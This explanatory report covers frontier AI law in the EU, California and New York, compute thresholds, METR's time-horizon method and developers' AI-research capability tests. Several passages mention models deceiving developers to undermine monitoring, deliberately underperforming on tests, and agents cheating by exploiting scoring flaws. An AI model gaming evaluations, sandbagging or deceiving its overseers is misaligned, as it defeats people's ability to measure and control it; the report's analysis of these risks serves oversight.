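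California and New York both cover internal use. The developer's framework must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that the model gets around oversight there. In California, the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Under New York's RAISE Act (text on the New York State Senate website), the developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

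For coding agents, the confidential summary may be the only disclosure the law requires for months. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties for use, and giving the model to outside evaluators doesn't count. Before that release, the developer's staff may be using the model to write much of the company's code.

The laws treat incidents separately from test results. One kind of "critical safety incident" is a frontier model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Researchers can therefore test for such deception without filing an incident report each time they find it, though the finding may still belong in the developer's risk assessment. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to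 report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Both states require notice within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million revenue | Same as California |
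| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, with detail in a voluntary code | Developer's own published framework | Developer's own published framework |
| Who sees results | AI Office | Public summaries at release; confidential summaries on internal use | Public summaries at release; confidential summaries on internal use |
| Maximum main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
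| In force | Model duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Holding developers to their own policies

In California and New York, a large frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, even if its promises were voluntary when it first made them, and the attorney general can sue. The developer must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though both states excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

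If a developer's framework promises an outside test before any model gets write access to the company's source code, skipping the test to save two weeks would be a violation even if the model turned out to be harmless. If the framework had promised only to "consider" outside testing, skipping it would probably not be a violation. Precise thresholds similarly make test results stronger evidence. A score above a clear numerical threshold, with none of the promised safeguards in place, would be strong evidence for a prosecutor. It would be much harder to prove that a company was wrong to decide its model was not yet "substantially accelerating" research.

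This gives companies a reason to write vague policies. The main check on vagueness is public criticism, since neither state requires a regulator to approve the framework. Companies can also loosen a policy, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are small for companies this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

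Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence that a company's account differs from its test results. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection also covers dangers from models below the 10²⁶-operation threshold.

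Two bills in the New York Senate would reduce reliance on developers' judgement of themselves. One would have an independent verifier report each year on whether a developer had followed its framework, where the framework was unclear, and whether its redactions were proper. The other, from Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The second bill would do more about weak promises, because a verifier could find that a developer had followed a framework that requires very little.

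New York spent the autumn preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Its new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without registering and paying a share of the office's costs. Registration covers ownership and contact details, so it gives the state no assurance about the model.

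Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reported. It isn't clear that the RAISE Act would allow this. The office can make rules to implement the Act and can consider further reporting requirements, but the Act has no provision on how developers must build or shut down a model.

The new office can share incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies, and those reports stay exempt from public disclosure. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help because one state may see only a few worrying results, and a pattern might become visible only when several states combine their reports.

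### Testing by public bodies

Governments can also test models themselves. The European Commission has the legal power to evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model for this purpose.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has relied on agreements with developers for early access to their models. It tests models for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, as well as for autonomy, and it tests their safeguards. It built the RepliBench replication tests. The institute keeps some of its tests private, so developers have less chance to train on them.

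The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2024 it and the British institute jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. To test AI development skills, the American team had the model try to improve the quality or speed of machine-learning systems, and scored it on a scale from no improvement to the best that people had achieved. These tasks were closer to AI research than ordinary programming exercises are, though each was still well defined and scored automatically.

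Public testing can also affect how a company releases a model. OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the US government's request. Neither state law would have let an official order this restriction because of a test result. A request can be quicker than a legal process, and it can draw on classified information about threats that the developer doesn't have. But requests work only while companies agree to them. Pre-release testing also comes late for dangers that arise inside the company before release.

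New York is adding its own public tester, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are safe and secure, and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre their unreleased models, so the centre's usefulness for frontier agents may depend on the access it can negotiate.

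### Computing power, ability or company size

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This weakens the computing threshold in both state laws. Some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier, and many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, according to passages quoted in a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it is comparable with the legal definition.

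Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. But the states' main duties apply to particular frontier models, so a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, or send California an assessment of its internal use, however well the model writes software. The EU's lower threshold would cover any of these models that used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission could designate others.

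McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would miss capable models, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in. A lower threshold might not have brought it under the rules, because California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury, a catastrophe, or deception aimed at the developer's own controls. Breaking into another company's systems does not by itself meet any of these criteria.

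Anthropic supported SB 53 with the 10²⁶ training-compute threshold as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The proposal is more credible because Anthropic would be adding to its own obligations.

Lowering the threshold would help only for a limited time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a year's progress, a developer that needed 10²⁶ operations to reach some level of ability would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Soon after that, it could build an equally capable model below the new threshold. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more developers. The AI Act partly addresses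 this problem by letting the Commission update the Act's threshold as algorithms improve.

There is still a strong case for a computing threshold. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computing a model will use, and so whether it will need a safety framework, secure systems and a plan for testing. The model's abilities become clear only once it exists, when someone could already steal it. The amount of computing is also hard to dispute. Engineers may disagree about details, but they don't have to decide whether a model could "substantially accelerate" research.

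An ability threshold can also reward poor testing. If a high score brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason to use a weak scaffold, cut short its efforts to elicit the model's abilities, or choose easy tasks. A model might also deliberately underperform. When a test saturates, regulators need a new one just as the models become most worrying. A computing threshold avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how well anyone tested the model.

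SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two considerations favour definitions based on computing power. The third is less clear, because companies usually keep their training figures secret, and McCandlish said outsiders had commonly overestimated Anthropic's. An auditor with access to a company's records could check the figures, but the public could not.

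Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two coding agents built on the same pretrained model could therefore have the same loss but very different abilities.

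Company size is a better guide to who can afford to comply. A law based on size could also cover all of a developer's strongest systems, including small, efficient ones that staff use internally. But both states measure size by the previous year's revenue, and a well-funded laboratory with no product may have almost none. Both also require a developer to meet the computing test as well as the revenue test, so the revenue test narrows coverage and cannot bring in an efficient model that falls below 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

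These measures suit different decisions. Computing power works well as an early filter for who must prepare and test, provided regulators can update the threshold and add models that fall below it. It is a much weaker guide to how closely a developer should supervise a particular agent. McCandlish asks for rules that keep a lower computing threshold but also consider a model's actual abilities and how fast AI is accelerating research. The EU's combination of a presumption and individual designation comes closest to that, although it relies on the Commission noticing an unusually capable model and having good enough evidence to act.

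## Tests scored by how long tasks take people

A law or company policy that depends on what a model can do needs a way to measure it. For coding agents, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as hours of human work. People can understand that without knowing anything about the tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart of time horizons with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. But one of the method's main authors at METR (2026) wrote in January that many people overstate the measure's precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

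### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 draws on three collections. HCAST supplies 157 tasks, many of which involve several steps. RE-Bench supplies five harder problems in AI research, such as working out a scaling law, which relates a model's size and training to its performance. Another 66 very short software tasks extend the range of task lengths down to about a second. Each task is self-contained, so someone new to the project can do it from the instructions, and a program marks the result as pass or fail.

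METR then finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable timing, perhaps because nobody succeeded, an expert or staff member estimates the length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have estimated lengths.

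METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff next test the agent. They first try the model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run it about six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. Staff look for runs in which the agent may have cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, both by hand and with automatic checks. Several people review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

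To turn the passes and fails into a single number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A March note from METR (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half. For any success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

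If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1, its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are one to one on a 16-hour task, two to one (67%) on an eight-hour task, and four to one (80%) on a four-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is therefore four hours.

Real curves can be shallower than this. In METR's March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. Someone who saw only the 12-hour figure could badly overestimate the length of the tasks the model would usually get right.

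### What the number leaves out

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks in a row doesn't give a model a long horizon either. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault and the next step depends on what has already failed.

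The 50% figure also combines tasks the agent always fails with tasks it fails only some of the time. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Rerunning the agent after a failure therefore often won't help, and a supervisor can't tell from the horizon alone which tasks it will keep failing.

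The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, since an experienced employee who knows the project would be faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

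Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found that they were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The January essay put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even the 80% horizon may be too lenient a standard for delegating work. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where errors are serious and hard to spot. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than its entire January suite contains. Almost all of those tasks would have to be free of mistakes, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

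### How the estimates have changed

METR's original paper, in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 suite added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

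The new suite gave different results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed most of the difference to the new mix of tasks and to random variation, and a small part to new software for running the tests. Growth looked faster because older models scored lower and newer ones higher. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the long-run figure stayed at about seven months.

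In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalised steep slopes and made every curve a little too shallow. For the strongest models, this extended the curve towards longer tasks and raised the 50% horizon. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
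| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

All these estimates use the January suite, but only the last two include the March correction. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The intervals widen sharply for the highest estimates because the suite has few tasks that the best models fail. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

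Even specialists underestimated how quickly models would reach that point. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes a January forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, but thought the forecast already looked much too conservative.

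### The November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks to measure newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they say in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". They added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended.

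The exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that working week is about 40 hours, models have already reached the level that Cotra gave a one-in-five chance.

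The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The original trend implied that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A working month is about two doublings beyond a working week, so at the newer rate models would take seven or eight months to get from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon.

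News coverage has made it unclear how much the pace has changed. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the rate since 2023 on the January suite, so the new figure is modestly faster than that rate and much faster than the original.

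METR also included tasks that depend on judgement, because progress on ordinary coding may not carry over to them. Models learn coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer immediately. It may take months to find out whether someone has chosen a good research direction, and even then experts may disagree.

One of the new tasks asked models to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design could meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

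These results are some of the best evidence that a model's horizon on checkable tasks overstates its ability to do research independently. Designing an evaluation is real research work, and the people who scored the designs knew what they needed. But METR used only a few judgement tasks, and staff preferences may have affected the scores. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Models also improved on the design task over the year, so their weakness there may not last.

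Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He said a fuller understanding would need much more research.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

When a suite has few long tasks, a handful of them can move a strong model's horizon by hours. In METR's March analysis, leaving out the 34 tasks it had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate because the model is particularly good at optimisation problems like these. But a suite with five more problems of some other kind could have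 given a very different figure.

The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model look weaker on the 50% horizon alone when its performance has improved. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes, which made the curve shallower and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

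The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of staff estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of these errors, extremely long times are more likely than others to be overestimates. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

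Other errors push the horizon down. METR ignores attempts in which people failed, even though someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took these failures into account and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

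METR's main reply is that the trend matters more than any one model's score. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so misjudging some of their lengths by a factor of two or three has little effect on the long-run doubling time. ErnestScribbler's results support this. A systematic error in human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would move individual models' horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

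This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but a weaker one of the recent pace. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if staff consistently overestimate or underestimate how long the longest tasks take, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related worry that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones and could change the doubling time. The public data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

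The same problem could affect the 3.6-month figure. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If staff overestimate very long tasks by more than they overestimate short ones, growth will look faster than it is. An error in the model's level matters less for planning than an error in the growth rate. If a task estimated at 40 hours takes people 20, the model is one doubling behind where METR places it, and at the recent rate it would catch up in less than four months.

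### What longer tasks would measure

The time horizon also depends on tasks getting steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models, using a method like those exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions. Difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase and looks the same on METR's chart.

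Their curve, which allows for this flat stretch, predicted results on unseen tasks better than their comparison version of METR's curve. Most of the improvement was for older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. They did not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's general ability directly from its results, without converting it into human time, the rescaled trend was almost the same as METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to progress even where its estimates in hours are wrong.

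Nguyen and Fithian's data stopped at tasks of 30 hours, and they saw no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same line. Very long tasks might be no harder for AI than 30-hour ones, or they might be far harder. A horizon of a working week is above 30 hours, so the meaning of the latest figures is less certain than the meaning of a five-hour horizon was.

Longer-range forecasts are even less certain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes for the trend and finds that they fit the data equally well. If the horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate, it reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the growth rate rises, it reaches that point between mid-2028 and early 2032. The January METR essay gives reasons for similar caution about horizons of months or years. All the tasks behind its estimates were self-contained,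 whereas most projects of that length require people to work together. Nobody has defined whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work alone for three years or would need regular feedback, as an employee does from a manager.

According to the same critique, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. That claim is probably too strong, since METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, so the curve already reflects much of this variation. METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results, including simple averages over tasks of similar length, and found that reasonable methods differed by about a factor of two at the 80% level. For recent models, the alternatives tended to raise the 80% horizon.

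### Clean tasks and messy work

METR concedes much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. Its researchers usually build tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the trend. Automatic scoring creates a deeper problem, because any task that a program can score is also suitable for reinforcement learning, so models get a great deal of practice on work that resembles the tests. To avoid overestimating how well models would do on real jobs, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than AI companies build for training, and those companies have far more money.

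Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's suite. Prices in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need, but they didn't predict whether models succeeded. The METR essay describes the reason as unclear. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

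The judgement tasks are METR's most substantial response so far, and their results partly confirm the critics' suspicion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart. Results on clean tasks are still useful for assessing some dangers. A person or an agent trying to break into a computer can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so clean tasks may match this kind of threat more closely than they match ordinary office work.

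### Decisions that a time horizon can support

The growth rate is most useful for deciding when to start building safeguards. Suppose a company needs nine months to improve its security and wants to finish before its models have a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If horizons double every seven months, it can wait until its best model reaches about 70 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, it has to start at about 30 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has already passed, according to the reported figures. The company should plan for the faster rate, because finishing after the models arrive would be much worse than starting early.

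The same reasoning applies to how often a company tests its models. Anthropic can go up to six months between risk reports. At the November rate, the best horizon would more than triple in that time, so an argument that relied on a model's limited ability could be out of date before the next report.

Short time horizons also used to support the argument that a model was incapable of serious harm. A model that usually failed at ten-minute programming jobs was very unlikely to carry out complicated sabotage that would take an engineer several days. This argument no longer works for the best models.

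The European Commission could also use a horizon as evidence of a model's autonomy when it considers designating the model under the AI Act. A tenfold gap between two models' horizons would be strong evidence that one is more capable, but a 20% gap would not, and METR sees little point in caring about differences that small. Whether a rule set at exactly 40 hours applied to a model would therefore depend heavily on which tasks METR chose.

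Regulators also can't count on having a figure in time. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and sometimes long after their release. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a horizon. A developer that wants to use a horizon to decide whether its own staff may use a new model has to arrange the test itself.

For a team leader deciding how closely to review an agent's code, the team's own records of how often the agent fails and how often reviewers catch the failures are a better guide than its time horizon. Even at its 80% horizon, an agent fails one task in five, and the horizon doesn't measure whether those failures are obvious crashes or subtle errors that pass the project's tests. METR's results on judgement give a reason to keep people in charge of choosing research directions and designing evaluations, even where agents write nearly all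 the code.

METR doesn't use its tests to decide whether a developer has crossed a capability threshold. METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September to gather evidence on whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, and whether the new model would. It used five tasks, including a constrained contest in training a small language model and a test based on people's ratings of conceptual arguments. METR said it did not mean to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

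## The tests developers run before release

A developer that needs to know before release whether its model is close to a research threshold can't wait for METR's figures, so it runs its own tests. It reports the results in a system card, the document it publishes with each release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all tested their models on small AI research tasks, such as finding the bug in a failed experiment or making a training program run faster. Developers meant the tests to support the argument that if a model fails at small research jobs, it can't do large ones. Anthropic can no longer argue this from its older tasks, because its models now beat the best human scores on many of them.

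### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI introduced five replacement tests for self-improvement in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of the old tests, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming saturated, and another, OPQA, included problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI used the replacements again in September to test GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | What the agent has to do | What OpenAI scores it against |
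|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Solutions that took experienced researchers hours to days |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a fast low-level program for OpenAI's own chips | The speed of an existing program |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | The original training time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a partly trained model in five hours | A version already trained to follow instructions |
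| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems from data-science competitions | Strong solutions generated with extra computing power |

The debugging test is the closest to a researcher's everyday work. The agent must search a large codebase, look through the experiments and work out what went wrong. In six of the tasks, it must rediscover misbehaviour by a model, or a faulty training environment, without any hint of what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's score as 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. That is better than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the cut-off OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. With so few bugs, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way, so a different selection of bugs could have put Astra noticeably closer to the cut-off or further from it.

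In the NanoGPT test, the agent gets one graphics processor and can change the training code however it likes, as long as the resulting model is good enough. Its score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

If training originally took 100 minutes and the agent cuts it to 40, the score is 60%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would cut the same run to about 28 minutes, or 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that tuning a small training run doesn't show that a model can plan and operate a frontier-scale one.

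PostTrainBench Lite leaves more decisions to the agent. The agent starts with a model that has learned only to predict text, and must choose the training data, method and experiments that will most improve the model's score on a given benchmark. The agent earns 0 if the model doesn't improve and 1 if it matches the instruction-trained version. GPT-5.6 Sol beat its predecessor, but OpenAI found that its models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. When they reasoned for longer, they sometimes tuned their work so closely to the evaluation that performance suffered, which OpenAI calls a poor research decision.

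OpenAI concluded that neither Astra nor any of the GPT-5.6 models reaches High, the level at which a model helps as much as a mid-career engineer assigned to every researcher. The tests support that conclusion only indirectly, because they measure whether an agent can finish an assigned task, while the threshold concerns how much it helps people with their own work. An agent that solved three-quarters of the debugging tasks might save a team a great deal of time, and one that solved all of them might still be little help to a researcher whose main problem was deciding what to try next.

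### Anthropic's and Google's tasks

Anthropic's older suite included similar tasks, such as speeding up training code, writing fast low-level programs and replicating research. Anthropic ran one fixed optimisation task at every release, and the results show how quickly a human comparison can lose its value. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to make the program about 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 3 times as fast in May 2025, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of an Anthropic report. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast.

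The task comes with a working program and a clock, so the agent can try an idea, see at once whether it helped and try another. Someone choosing between two research programmes gets no such feedback, so this result doesn't show that the model does research 13 times as well as a person.

A scale with a maximum of 100% can also make a very large improvement look small. On a scale like the one OpenAI uses for NanoGPT, a fourfold speed-up would score 75% and a 52-fold speed-up 98%. The two companies' tasks are different, so their results aren't comparable.

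Google also reports research-engineering tests for its Gemini models. Such tests are more relevant to Google DeepMind's automation level, which depends on what a model can do, than to its acceleration level, which depends on how fast AI is progressing.

### The inability argument step by step

A developer that uses these tests to show that a model is safe is making an inability argument:

1. To cause the harm, a model needs ability X.
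2. A model with X would pass test T.
3. Evaluators made a serious attempt to get the model to pass T, and it failed.
4. Therefore the model lacks X and can't cause the harm.

For automated research, X might be the ability to do everything an AI research team does, and T might be a day's programming. A model that can't complete a day's programming can't run the team's projects for months.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three steps. METR disputed step 1 in its objection to Anthropic's February risk report, arguing that AI research could speed up substantially well before full automation.

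Step 2 fails if the test is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken, and warns that such flaws can lead to misrepresented safety cases. If all the broken tasks rejected correct answers, a perfect model would score only about 70%, so no model would reach a developer's cut-off of 80%.

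Step 3 depends on elicitation. OpenAI describes its results in the Astra card as a lower bound, because a better scaffold, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its tests missed. It also says it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra covertly underperforming on purpose.

When a model saturates the test, step 3 no longer holds, because the model has passed. The developer still can't conclude that the model has X. Under step 2, models with X pass, but models without X may pass too, just as many people who can do a day's programming couldn't run a research team.

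Some invented figures show what the developer loses. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has X, and expect it to pass 95% of the time if it has X and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If the model fails, the chance that it has X falls to 0.7%, which is very reassuring. If it passes, the chance rises to about 35%, which is worrying but far from proof.

If general progress in coding means that models without X also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, where it started, and so does a failure. The developer has lost its best reason for thinking the model safe, even though the model is no more dangerous than it was before the test. Until the developer has a harder test or a different kind of evidence, it can't use the score to justify lighter oversight.

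### Anthropic's tests from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.1

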